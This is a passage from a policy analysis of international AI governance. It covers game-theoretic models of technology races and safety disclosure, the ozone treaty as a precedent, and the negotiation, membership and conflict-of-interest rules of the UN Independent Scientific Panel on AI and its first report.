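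The interviewers asked each person how likely it was that, if countries carried out their existing pledges, the world would warm by less than 2°C, 2 to 3°C, 3 to 4°C, or more than 4°C by 2100. They then specified a path for emissions after 2030, showed the projections of 30 climate models for that path, and asked for the four probabilities again. Somebody without private information about the models should have repeated the models' forecast.

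About 19% did so almost exactly, and 61% moved toward the forecast. But 18% did not change any of their four estimates. On average, people's new answers were closer to their old ones than to the forecast, at distances of 0.21 and 0.32 on a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. Negotiators ended up further from the forecast than the other policymakers at the conference did.

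Some of this stubbornness may be reasonable. The opening question let respondents make their own judgement about emissions after 2030, and a delegate who found the specified path implausible might have kept answering that question. Bosetti and colleagues say they cannot rule this out. They also suggest that negotiators hesitate to give an answer that departs from their country's position. European business students who had prepared for months to play delegates in a simulated climate conference began with similar beliefs but moved closer to the forecast, which fits that suggestion. The students were also less confident in their initial estimates, however, so national loyalty may not explain the whole difference.

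The way the projections were presented affected the policymakers' answers but not the students'. Some people saw only a box with the average and range of the projections, while others also saw a dot for each of the 30 models. Policymakers who saw every model gave answers closer to the forecast, except for warming above 4°C. This improvement is easy to make, and an AI assessment could similarly print the results of individual studies beside its overall judgement. Its writers should test the format on delegates first, since a test on students would have missed the effect.

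Delegates to AI talks might be easier to persuade than the people in Paris, because they have had less time to settle on a view, or harder, because AI has no set of 30 comparable models that all forecast the same quantity. The experiment does not show which is right. It also measured beliefs, while delegates act on instructions. The median respondent thought there was only an 8% chance of staying below 2°C under the existing pledges. The conference then agreed to aim for well below 2°C, so a shared expectation did not prevent a bolder target, though the target does not show that the delegates expected to meet it.

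### When the missing fact is a rival's strength

Evidence about a danger differs from evidence about a competitor. A government that learns how close its rival is to a powerful technology may relax or hurry. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models when each happens.

Two states race to build a dangerous technology. Each has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety. The state with the better performance is more likely to win, and the winner then uses the technology. The technology works with a probability equal to the winner's safety. Otherwise, a disaster hits both states. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus the "enmity" between the two states if its rival wins safely.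 At an enmity of 0.9, a rival's safe victory is worth only 0.1.

In the model, decisiveness is how much a lead in performance affects who wins the race. Luck matters when decisiveness is low, so a weaker state may well win, but when it is very high the slightest lead is enough to win. More decisive races are generally more dangerous because a small cut in safety raises a state's chance of winning by more.

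In the extreme case, the better performer always wins and both states know each other's capability. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without tempting the laggard to overtake. If enmity is 0.9 and the leader is ahead by 0.45, it can choose a safety of 0.5, which leaves a one-half chance of disaster. The laggard could overtake only by cutting its own safety to 0.05, for an expected payoff of 0.05. Letting the leader win gives it 0.1 × 0.5, also 0.05, so it gains nothing by overtaking.

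The leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 0.9, a lead of 0.09 gives a safety of 0.1 and a 90% chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.9 or more gives full safety and no risk. Public knowledge of capabilities therefore lowers the risk when the leader is far ahead and raises it when the race is close.

Under secrecy, a state knows only its own capability, so it cannot tell when a rival is close and react. A strong state assumes that it is probably ahead and takes more care, while a weak one assumes that it is behind and cuts corners. Whether openness or secrecy is safer overall depends on decisiveness. In the main numerical example in Emery-Xu and colleagues, openness is safer when decisiveness is below about 6, and secrecy is safer above it. At a value of 6, a performance lead of 0.1 wins roughly 65% of the time. States that do not know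 even their own capability never run a higher risk than states that do, so in this model, informing governments of their own capability never reduces the risk.

The historical examples are less clear-cut than the mathematics. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders boasted of missiles they did not have, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. The United States rushed to catch up, then learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to its own 40. Emery-Xu and his colleagues argue that honest disclosure might have prevented this race. Ignorance may have started it, but the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, after it had learned the truth, so something else must have helped to keep the race going.

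AI is hard to place in this model because the race depends on performance, and computing power is only an input. The large American share of the world's computing power therefore does not establish a commanding lead. A shared assessment can avoid part of this problem by describing dangers common to all advanced systems without ranking national programmes.

The separation is not perfect, because news of a danger can also be news of progress. When Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, defenders learned that they had vulnerabilities to fix, but competitors also learned that somebody had built such a model. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) analyses a laboratory that can publish proof of a hazard and a rival that decides whether to speed up. The rival believes the warning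 and knows that haste has become riskier, but it may still speed up if dangerous findings are a strong enough sign that the laboratory is ahead. The most advanced laboratories stay silent more often because they have the most to lose if rivals speed up.

In the same model, however, voluntary warnings reduce the total risk compared with silence, even though they provoke some racing, if a laboratory's only reward for speaking is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too. Outside rewards for reporting can change that result by prompting warnings whose competitive effects outweigh their benefits. Warning through a narrower, confidential channel provokes less racing than a public warning. Ding does not claim to have shown any of this in practice, and says that public records cannot establish whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

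Emery-Xu and colleagues leave out the possibility of an agreement, but they note that information plays another role once states can base their actions on what others do, which is the case that matters for distrust. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that would each stop developing a risky technology if the other stopped too. If the firms see each other's decisions immediately, they never push the technology beyond a definite point. Each can safely stop there because it knows its rival will see this and follow. If they learn of each other's decisions too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes.

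When each firm has only moderate trust in the other's rationality, faster detection can undo an arrangement in which both would have stopped immediately, because each firm then loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. Only much faster detection restores the arrangement.

The companion model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets firms pause and resume development while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the risk of outrunning that research is low, the firms race. At intermediate risk, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. At high risk, only restraint is stable. Credible evidence that the risk is high could therefore change the behaviour of firms that care only about profit. But restraint is harder to sustain when firms can develop capabilities internally and reveal them later, because a firm that cheats can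 build a larger lead before anyone responds.

These are theories about two profit-seeking firms, although Fudenberg and Koh think they may also apply to the United States and China. The theories suggest that two delegations who distrust each other need current information about conduct, such as which models exist inside the laboratories and whether a promised pause is real. An annual review of published research can establish that a pause would be worth having, but it is a poor source of information about conduct, which would have to come from inspectors or some other form of verification.

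### The ozone treaty

Diplomats often cite the protection of the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet radiation, as proof that science can produce agreement. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams, could destroy the layer. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Robert Watson, a leader of the international ozone assessments, said in an interview published by Gibson (2015) that the treaty froze the use of CFCs and required a 50% cut by the end of the century.

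The science was far from settled when governments signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone. British researchers had reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985, but nobody had yet proved what caused it. The decisive measurements came from research flights there in August and September 1987, and scientists announced the preliminary results about two weeks after the signing. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later told the US Senate that governments had accepted substantial short-term costs to guard against "speculative future dangers", meaning dangers that rested on theory (Benedick 2005). He recalls elsewhere that, during the talks, few observers believed governments could agree on any strong controls.

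An international assessment published in 1986 gave the delegations a common account of the chemistry, and without it they would have had little to negotiate about. But they did not wait for proof, because a plausible and serious risk was enough for them.

The cost of limiting CFCs was unusually manageable. The United States had banned them from most spray cans in 1978, so manufacturers in one large market already knew how to make spray cans without them. DuPont, the biggest producer, indicated in 1986 that it could develop substitutes for other uses within about five years if regulation created demand for them. American producers also feared that Congress or the courts would restrict them at home while their European competitors carried on, so an international limit was better for their business than a purely American one. European producers had less reason to welcome an international limit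 and lobbied for weaker controls.

The threshold game shows why this mattered so much. When the threshold could lie anywhere between 50 and 150, each state would have given up 10 to contribute and gained only 3, so all ten refused. If a new technology let states achieve the same restraint by giving up only 2, full contribution would become stable without any improvement in the science. New technology can therefore sometimes help a treaty more than further research into the danger.

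The negotiators also changed the incentives. Article 4 of the *Montreal Protocol* (1987) restricts trade in the controlled substances with countries outside the treaty, which made it much less attractive to stay out and supply the market that others had given up. Barrett and Dannenberg cite these restrictions as the kind of enforcement that governments need when fear of the danger is not enough to sustain an agreement. Article 5 addressed the dispute over who should pay by giving developing countries with low consumption ten extra years to comply. That was not enough for China and India, which stayed out until governments agreed in 1990 to create a fund for the costs of switching. More evidence about chlorine would not have persuaded them to pay for a problem that richer countries had caused.

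Science had its clearest effect after the treaty was signed, through reviews that the treaty requires. Under Article 6 of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, published by UNEP, governments must assess the control measures "beginning in 1990, and at least every four years thereafter". Before each review, panels of experts report on the latest scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. Governments can then vote to tighten the limits on substances already under control, and the result binds every party without each country having to ratify a new treaty. In 1990 they agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for developed countries forward to 1996.

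This rule let cautious governments sign a moderate treaty on uncertain evidence, because nobody had to guess the correct limit in 1987. It also meant that each assessment had a decision to inform. Participants still disagree about how well the system worked. Watson thought the progression from scientific understanding to policy "wasn't bad", but he acknowledged that Rowland had found it very slow. Both views are defensible, since governments moved quickly by diplomatic standards but did not act on this scale until 13 years after the original warning.

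For AI, the review rule is easier to copy than the economic conditions. A handful of companies make the most capable models, just as a handful made most CFCs, so there are relatively few producers to regulate. But CFC makers could expect to sell the replacement, whereas an AI developer that gives up a powerful model has no equally profitable substitute. A government that sees the model as a source of military or economic strength will also be reluctant to give it up. The UN AI panel reports regularly, as the ozone panels do, but governments have not yet agreed on common limits that they could tighten in response.

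Climate negotiators had better knowledge than ozone negotiators but faced worse economics. Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, points out that ozone science developed late and protection came swiftly, while efforts to control warming had failed despite many decades of research on carbon dioxide. He uses this contrast to question the "linear model", in which scientists establish the facts and policy follows. Fossil fuels ran most of the world's economy, and no group of chemical companies could replace them within a few years. Rich and poor countries also disagreed about who should pay, given how unequally they had contributed to the problem. The threshold also remained uncertain. Barrett and Dannenberg cite evidence that the polar ice sheets once tipped somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and a range that wide lets each country hope that its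 own emissions will not make the difference.

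## Writing the mandate and choosing the experts

The ozone panels served a treaty whose limits governments could tighten, but the diplomats who began designing the UN AI panel in New York in January 2025 had no such treaty to work from. Governments had agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create the panel, and the diplomats had to work out who would choose the experts, who would supervise them and what the experts would write.

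The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain led the talks. At the end of February, they used the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) to set out the ideas they had heard so far. The paper provided for open nominations and a selection committee to oversee them, but did not settle who would sit on it. The experts would publish an assessment at least once a year, warn governments early about new developments and "initiate targeted research" on gaps in capacity-building. Two weeks later, the largest bloc in the talks rejected the selection committee.

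### Should governments run the panel?

On 14 March the G77 asked for a structure similar to the IPCC's. Government representatives would form a plenary, and member states would elect a bureau, the small group that runs the body between plenary meetings. The working groups would consist of independent scientists chosen on merit through a transparent process. The bloc saw no need for a selection committee because governments and experts would be in separate tiers.

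It argued that a plenary would add legitimacy. A government that has helped to set the questions and the rules will find it harder to dismiss the answers the way governments dismissed the Global Biodiversity Assessment. A plenary also gives every country a seat by right, including states with so few AI researchers that they may never have a national on a panel of 40.

Northern states argued that the panel's credibility was at stake. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the G77, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that they "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Denmark's representative, speaking for the European Union when the resolution passed, said that the EU had consistently put the panel's scientific independence first, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. One worry is that governments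 could censor a finished text. Governments that elect the bureau can also influence a report before anyone has written it, for instance through a bureau that gives an awkward subject no working group. Some of those governments also host the companies under assessment. Plenaries are also slow, and Oweke puts the biodiversity panel's cycle at three years, by which time most of the AI models in a report would be obsolete.

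Oweke describes his bloc's request as a "tenuous link" through which governments could give administrative guidance. The March statement asked for much more, so either the bloc lowered its demands during the talks or he remembers them as more modest than they were.

The two sides were partly arguing about different powers. Governments can put questions to a panel without much harm to its credibility, because the experts remain free to give an unwelcome answer. Letting governments pick the people who run the panel is riskier, because a bureau that owes its election to them may avoid an unwelcome answer even if no government asks it to. A compromise could have given governments a say over topics and procedure but not over people. Instead, states gave themselves the final vote on the members and almost no formal say in anything else.

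### A committee for each side

The zero draft of 19 March proposed two committees. According to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, the Secretary-General would appoint an Expert Committee of 20, which would define the research areas, appoint the working group chairs and oversee everything the panel published. The General Assembly would elect an Advisory Committee of 40 to "contribute" to that work.

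The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) reproduced the draft clause by clause with its own comments. The draft divided the 40 advisory seats equally among the UN's five regional groups, or eight each. A bloc had asked for a plenary of governments, but the draft offered an election of individuals, who would have served in a personal capacity with no power to make decisions. Another committee could have overruled them.

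To try to fix this, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), an Oxford group, proposed keeping 40 seats but giving them to states in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. The General Assembly would elect 40 governments to an advisory council for three years, with three or four seats reserved for each region and the rest filled by open election. The council would approve the Secretary-General's slate of experts, advise on the budget and vote on the main annual report.

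An Expert Committee of 15 to 20 people with no current ties to industry or government would sit under the council. It would run four working groups, on capabilities and risks, wider impacts, access to AI, and sustainable development. Each group would also have 15 to 20 outside specialists, so the scheme would need 75 to 100 experts. Companies and civil society would each have their own advisory council.

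Morse and her colleagues cite two precedents. At the International Civil Aviation Organization, a council of 36 states appoints the technical commission, and at the International Atomic Energy Agency, a board of 35 states approves safety standards. These precedents show that a few dozen governments can supervise specialists in a technical field. But both organizations mainly work on standards and inspections, and neither has to persuade scientists that a review of the literature is honest.

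The plan would have given governments a real but narrow channel. Its political weakness is that 153 of the UN's 193 members would be off the council at any time, so countries that complain of exclusion would be hard to persuade. Morse and colleagues also want a norm that the leading AI countries always have seats, because the panel would be damaged without them. But a norm cannot make a country take its seat, and the United States, which thinks the UN is exceeding its mandate, might well have left its seat empty.

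### From the first revision to the resolution

The first revision, of 15 May, came closest to what the G77 had asked for. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, a new "Plenary on AI" under the General Assembly would meet twice a year to hear the panel's reports and give it input. A single panel of 40 experts replaced the two expert committees, and an Independent Appointment Committee of 20 would choose the panel's members. Member states would nominate ten of the committee's members for the plenary to elect, and the Secretary-General would appoint the other ten. If the committee had decided by simple majority, the ten members nominated by states could have blocked a candidate together, but they would have needed one more vote to approve one.

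By mid-June the draft no longer included the plenary or the appointment committee. Under the second revision, the UN General Assembly would appoint 40 people from a "closed list" that the Secretary-General recommended. This version seems to have had little support outside the negotiations. *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), by Global Partners Digital, a human-rights organisation that had followed every draft, calls it a "clear regression" towards a more state-centric process. It also reports that the G77, a bloc of 134 countries, could not support the draft because the bloc wanted primacy for member states and more help for developing countries.

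Both complaints make sense, because states had lost a permanent forum for supervising the panel and outside groups had lost a committee that might have shielded the candidates from politics.

The remaining changes were small and mostly concerned who could get onto the list. The third revision before the UN General Assembly allowed at most two members of the same nationality. The fourth replaced this with a limit on members from the same institution and dropped a reference to nominations from member states. In August the negotiators restored the nationality limit and the state nominations, and kept the institutional limit.

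| Text, 2025 | Who appoints the experts | Who oversees them | What they produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | Unsettled, with a selection committee to oversee open nominations | No body named | Assessments at least once a year, early warnings, optional briefs and research on capacity-building gaps |
| Zero draft, 19 March | The Secretary-General appoints 20 experts and the Assembly elects 40 advisers | The 20 experts oversee all outputs | One annual report on research trends, other assessments and technical briefs |
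| First revision, 15 May | A committee of 20, half from state nominations and half the Secretary-General's choice | A Plenary on AI discusses the work twice a year and gives input | One annual policy-relevant report and optional thematic briefs |
| Second revision, by mid-June | The Assembly, from the Secretary-General's closed list of 40 | No body, but the Assembly gives its views once a year | The same, now "non-prescriptive" |
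| Third revision | The Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list, with at most two members per nationality | No body, but the Assembly gives its views up to twice a year | The same |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | The same, but with at most two per affiliation instead | The same, in exchanges with the panel's co-chairs | The same |
| Adopted resolution, 26 August | The same, with at most two per nationality or affiliation | The same | The same |

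The northern states won on the main question. The members elect their own co-chairs and vice-chairs, and the panel has no plenary of governments. The G77 kept the Assembly's vote on the list, "due consideration" for candidates whom states nominate, and the exchanges of views. A United Nations transcript records one such exchange, an informal meeting of the Assembly's plenary at which its president, Annalena Baerbock, welcomed the panel's co-chairs. Governments can comment at these meetings but cannot instruct the panel. On the day of adoption, Iraq's delegate told the Assembly that the G77 had shown "considerable flexibility" and that this should not be taken as a compromise on its core priorities.

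### What the adopted clauses cost

The 40 members serve in a personal capacity, which frees them from instructions but also means no government has to stand behind what they write. They are also unpaid, and a UN official told reporters that the work would take significant personal time, Citizen Portal reports. A professor whose university counts the work as research can probably manage this, as can an employee whose company is glad to have someone on the panel, but it is harder for a lecturer with a full teaching load.

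States also limited the panel to existing research. The International Chamber of Commerce had asked for this in its comments on the zero draft, though many governments wanted to avoid duplicating other bodies' work and may have chosen this limit anyway. The limit matters most on subjects with the least published research. A member who suspects that a lending algorithm is failing rural borrowers in Senegal can cite an existing study but cannot commission a new one. The elements paper had proposed an exception for research on capacity gaps, the subject developing countries cared about most.

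The requirement that reports be "non-prescriptive" appeared only in the second revision. The G77 had wanted assessments of AI's "risks, opportunities, and governance", but the UN General Assembly settled on "opportunities, risks and impacts", which leaves governance off the list of things the panel assesses. The panel can presumably still report research on whether a testing rule reduced accidents, since that is a kind of impact. It is much less clear how far the panel may go in comparing different countries' laws, and a government whose law compared poorly could cite the mandate's wording in a complaint.

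The limit to non-military AI grew firmer with each draft. In the third revision, the resolution "focuses on" the civilian field, while in the adopted text the panel's own activities "are limited to" it. Global Partners Digital objected that many systems have both civilian and military uses. Software that finds survivors in drone footage after an earthquake can also find soldiers. The mandate allows the panel to assess the software's accuracy but not its use in targeting, even if the published research covers that use.

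Guterres seems to have expected the panel to do more than the resolution, read strictly, allows. According to Citizen Portal, when a journalist asked him in February 2026 about AI weapons and Gaza, he said the panel should clarify which technologies exist and how people are using them, so that governments can reduce the risks.

The two-person limits on nationality and affiliation do little to prevent members from being concentrated in one country or industry. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists two of the 40 members as nationals of the United States, but ten have their main post at an American university or company. These include a Senegalese and a Latvian computer scientist at Princeton, an Iranian at Carnegie Mellon and a German research director at Meta. Princeton and ETH Zurich have each reached the limit for one affiliation. The resolution does not limit how many members may work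 in one country or industry.

A nationality rule is still worth having, because a Nigerian professor in Canada may know things about Lagos that her Canadian colleagues do not. But it is a weak guarantee that the panel will include people who work under the conditions most developing countries face.

### From 2,600 candidates to 40

The Secretary-General's call for candidates ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN's digital office (ODET) then reviewed the candidates, as Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote* reports.

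Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy and head of ODET, told journalists that the reviewers had looked for globally recognised expertise in AI and had also considered geography and gender. Global Issues' *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres* (2026) reports 19 women and 21 men on the resulting list. The UN has made these criteria public, but not how the reviewers weighed them against each other, so rejected candidates cannot tell whether they were turned down for their expertise or their nationality.

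The panel's seats are unevenly divided among regions. By the regional groups that the UN uses for its elections, 15 members come from Western Europe and associated countries such as Canada and Australia, ten from Asia and the Pacific, eight from Africa, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Eastern Europe. If the zero draft's rule of eight seats per group had applied to the whole panel, it would have cut the first group from 15 members to eight and forced the reviewers to find eight Eastern Europeans, perhaps at the expense of stronger candidates elsewhere. The adopted resolution calls only for "balanced geographic representation", which leaves the Secretary-General to decide what balance means.

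Guterres announced the names on 4 February 2026, and the Assembly voted on 12 February. Governments had about a week to consider the 40 people who remained after UN officials had eliminated more than 98% of the applicants, and they had to accept or reject the list as a whole. The vote was 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions, and 72 member states recorded no position.

Ukraine's representative had "serious reservations" about one expert on the single list, whom Russia had nominated, the United Nations reports. He said the man had close links with Russian institutions, "including managing a leading State-owned bank", which suggested a conflict of interest. The expert is Andrei Neznamov. The UN's list describes him as chair of Russia's national commission on AI ethics and as managing director of human-centric AI at Sberbank, which is a post within the bank and doesn't mean he runs it.

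Ukraine supported the panel but opposed one of its members. It could have voted against him in an election for individual seats, but all 40 members were on a single list, so it could only abstain on all of them.

The Ukrainians also had no rule to appeal to, because the resolution bars UN employees from membership but not employees of governments or state-owned companies. A Japanese member chairs an expert committee under his country's Cabinet Office, and an Australian member is a research director at the national science agency. Given the war, Ukraine may have had good reason to distrust this nominee, but a ban on state ties would have removed several people nobody objected to.

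### Company ties and conflicts of interest

Oweke reports that governments from all sides wanted to protect the panel from the technology industry, but that four of its 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. On the UN's list, they are Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya; Joëlle Barral, who leads research at Google DeepMind; Maximilian Nickel, a research director at Meta; and Silvio Savarese, chief scientist at Salesforce. They come from four countries and four companies, so neither of the two-person limits affected them.

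At least six members besides the four also have commercial interests, because they founded, run or work for a company. They include the Spanish co-founder of Multiverse Computing, the Cabo Verdean chief executive of CoastGIS, and Neznamov. Most of these firms are far smaller than Microsoft, but a founder may have more of her own money at stake than a salaried researcher.

Members promise not to speak for their employers, and they may well keep that promise, but their salaries still come from companies whose products they assess. The description of members that IT-Online carried, "independent of any government, company, or institution", is therefore true only of their role.

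Proposals made during the negotiations differed on how to handle experts with industry ties. The Global Digital Justice Forum, a civil-society coalition, wanted no industry-backed members and thought the panel could consult companies instead, according to CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum urges rights-based, independent and inclusive design*. Morse and her colleagues proposed keeping company employees off the main committee but allowing up to three people with industry ties in each working group. The International Chamber of Commerce argued that many AI breakthroughs come from companies and that the panel therefore needed their scientists.

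The chamber has a commercial interest in that argument, but it has some merit. Much of what matters about the most capable models is known only to the people who build them, and an academic may misread a result that an insider would recognise as routine. That doesn't mean the insider needs a vote on the text, because a panel can question a witness from Google without making her a member. This is roughly the Oxford solution, and the resolution allows members to consult outside experts informally.

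The European Union (2025) chose a stricter rule for the scientific panel that supports its AI Act. The panel's experts should be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. That rule would exclude the four company researchers and probably also Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, whose public-minded programme builds a large language model for Southeast Asia. Bias would have more serious consequences on the European panel, however, because its experts, whom the Commission appointed in June 2026, can alert regulators to systemic risks (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). A biased alert could lead to action against a competitor, whereas a biased paragraph in a UN report would mislead readers but have no binding effect.

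For the UN panel, states relied on disclosure to manage conflicts of interest. They weakened the requirement in the second revision, which only "encouraged" candidates to declare their interests, and restored it in the third. Under the adopted text, candidates must declare financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and must keep the declaration up to date if appointed. But states did not require anyone to publish the declarations, or say who should examine them or what should happen when a member has a conflict.

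Tucker and colleagues centred their July 2026 critique on this gap. The panel's first report contained no declarations of interest by individual members. Other scientific bodies offer models. The European Medicines Agency keeps a searchable database of its experts' declarations, and the World Health Organization discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish full declarations and set up a committee with rules on recusal, which means stepping aside from work in which a member has an interest.

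The five critics are not opponents of the panel. One of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it, and the five say they do not doubt the members' integrity.

Publication takes little effort and has few obvious drawbacks beyond some loss of privacy. Recusal is more awkward. Barral's field at Google DeepMind includes healthcare, which is also one of the seven domains in the panel's report. If she steps aside whenever Google has an interest in medical AI, the panel loses her on the subject she knows best. With 40 people and seven domains, each domain has on average fewer than six members if nobody covers two, so a single absence is noticeable. A milder rule might let such a member explain the evidence and comment on a draft but leave the final wording to others.

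The UN's FAQ says that disclosure and service in a personal capacity help keep the advice impartial. The official who briefed reporters in February promised safeguards against conflicts of interest when the panel exchanges information with private laboratories. Neither the FAQ nor the briefing referred to a written procedure for handling a declared conflict.

The question arose again in September, this time over donors. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026), an article in the British outlet, reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and said that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Such ties do not show that anyone changed a finding, but they do show the limits of a disclosure rule. The resolution requires candidates to declare their interests and donors' contributions to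 be public, but it assigns nobody to compare the two.

The July report offers some evidence against capture, because it criticises the way developers test their own systems, which no company would have asked its members to do. But outsiders can judge only what is in a report, not what a member persuaded colleagues to leave out, so published declarations would be useful even if every member has behaved perfectly.

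### Signs of a badly built mandate

One way to test a draft mandate is to imagine a dispute and check whether the text would settle it. If ten of the AI panel's 40 members think a finding is wrong, the resolution does not specify whether the other 30 can publish it anyway, or who decides. Oweke says governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague text "out of political expediency". For the climate and biodiversity bodies, a plenary of governments sets the rules of procedure. On the AI panel, the two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write the rules and then apply them, sometimes to disputes in which they have taken a side.

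This freedom is useful because experts can change a rule that isn't working without asking 193 governments. It would have been enough for states to require written rules by a certain date and to say who adopts them.

Another bad sign is a deadline set by a conference calendar. States scheduled the first Global Dialogue alongside an ITU summit in Geneva in 2026, and required the panel to present its annual report there, before they knew when the panel would exist. The selection then took 140 days from the opening of the call to the vote. The members elected their co-chairs on 3 March and published a report on 1 July, 120 days later. They called it preliminary, and the United Nations promised the first comprehensive report for 2027. That was an honest response to an unreasonable timetable, but governments had only a partial assessment for their first Dialogue.

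Who does the administrative work also matters, because the people who prepare drafts and agendas have influence that the mandate doesn't give them. Oweke writes that member states did not want to leave the secretariat to ODET. UN bodies compete for mandates and money, and governments feared that the advice would serve the adviser's own interests, so they asked for support from across the UN system. ODET still coordinates the secretariat, which includes members from ITU and UNESCO, so the three bodies that screened the candidates now also support the experts who were chosen. The UN says the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, but Tucker and colleagues still want a firewall between them, because ODET has its own policies to promote.

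Finally, a mandate can cause problems if all the experts' terms end at once. The zero draft would have let experts serve a second term and given the first Expert Committee only two years, so that appointments would be staggered. Neither provision was adopted, and all 40 terms end on 11 February 2029. Unless the Assembly arranges otherwise, the people who have learned how to write these reports will all leave then.

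The panel may not last that long. The G77 argued in March 2025 against any high-level review, but under the adopted text the Assembly "may" decide whether the panel continues during the review of the Compact that begins in September 2027. Its members will therefore write their first comprehensive report a few months before the governments that read it can vote on whether there should be another. A careful drafter would have scheduled that decision after two or three full reports and specified what happens to the panel if the Assembly holds its review without making a decision.

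## Gathering and weighing evidence about a fast-changing technology

States barred the UN AI panel from doing new research, so its members could use only evidence that others had chosen to produce. In the spring of 2026 this included laboratory tests of language models, employment records, classroom trials, economic forecasts and companies' reports on their own products, hardly any of which answered questions that diplomats had asked.

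To turn evidence about AI into a finding, experts have to choose a question, search for studies, judge their quality, say how confident they are in the result and record any disagreement. Scientists in other fields do the same, but their findings usually stay true for longer.

### From scattered studies to a finding

No study can answer a question as broad as "Will AI destroy jobs?", but researchers can check whether employment of young people has fallen in occupations where AI can do much of the work. Bengio and colleagues organized the 2026 International AI Safety Report around three questions of intermediate scope: what general-purpose AI can do now and may do later, what emerging risks it poses, and how well the available ways of managing those risks work. The UN AI panel covered topics ranging from farming to children's toys. That breadth suits 193 governments with different concerns,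 but it left less than two pages for the chapter on the economy.

In medicine, reviewers usually publish their search terms and their rules for including studies before they start, so that others can repeat the search and notice a slanted selection. The panel's account of its work in the United Nations report mentions a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings, but no search terms or inclusion rules. The reference list has 386 entries, including a few duplicates. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which the panel cites for the evidence dilemma, among other things, is listed twice. Besides Bengio, panel members Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf also worked on that report, as senior advisers. Delegates who find the same claim in both documents shouldn't count it as two independent confirmations.

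Experts judge a study by asking what it could have missed. The panel describes a randomised trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in the practice sessions than students without AI, and those whose chatbot gave only guided hints did 127% better. On a later test, the users of the ordinary chatbot fell behind. If the trial had ended with the practice sessions, the ordinary chatbot would have looked like a success.

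It also matters who did the research. The International AI Safety Report puts an asterisk on references that come mainly from AI companies, so readers can choose to discount them.

The IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, defines the terms it uses to express uncertainty. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" means at least 90%. The IPCC rates its confidence separately, based on the quantity and quality of the evidence and how well the studies agree. The UN AI panel defines no such scale. For example, it writes that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but readers cannot tell whether "may" means a chance of 1% or 40%.

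Bengio and colleagues deal with uncertainty mainly through forecasts and scenarios. They worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on forecasts of AI capabilities, and with the OECD on four scenarios for AI progress to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. They also separate risks with robust empirical evidence, such as harm from AI-generated media, from those that rest on laboratory studies, models and theory. These methods are more useful to planners than saying that something "may" happen, but a planner given a scenario without a probability must still guess how much to spend preparing for it.

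The panel records disagreement best in its discussion of the economy. At the low end, economists expect AI to raise total factor productivity (the output from a given amount of labour and capital) by less than 1% over ten years. Others project that AI will raise GDP by 5 to 7% over the same period. In one scenario of full automation, output rises tenfold while wages fall sharply.

At the launch of the panel's report, Bengio told reporters that economists typically reach different conclusions because they have different expectations of where AI is heading, according to the United Nations transcript. But a footnote in the report describes a large survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters in which nearly all the disagreement remained when respondents considered the same scenario for AI progress. They disagreed mostly about how labour markets would absorb the technology. If the survey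 is right, a labour ministry would learn more from studies of how firms and workers adjust than from better forecasts of AI's capabilities.

Disagreement within the panel is harder to see. Ressa called the report "the minimum we all agree on" and said that the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation. Limiting the report to this minimum protects the panel from the charge of alarmism, but governments can't learn from it how much further the most worried members would have gone, or what held the others back. A short statement of each side's reasons would have given them more information without requiring anyone to endorse the other side's view.

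The two groups had very different amounts of time.

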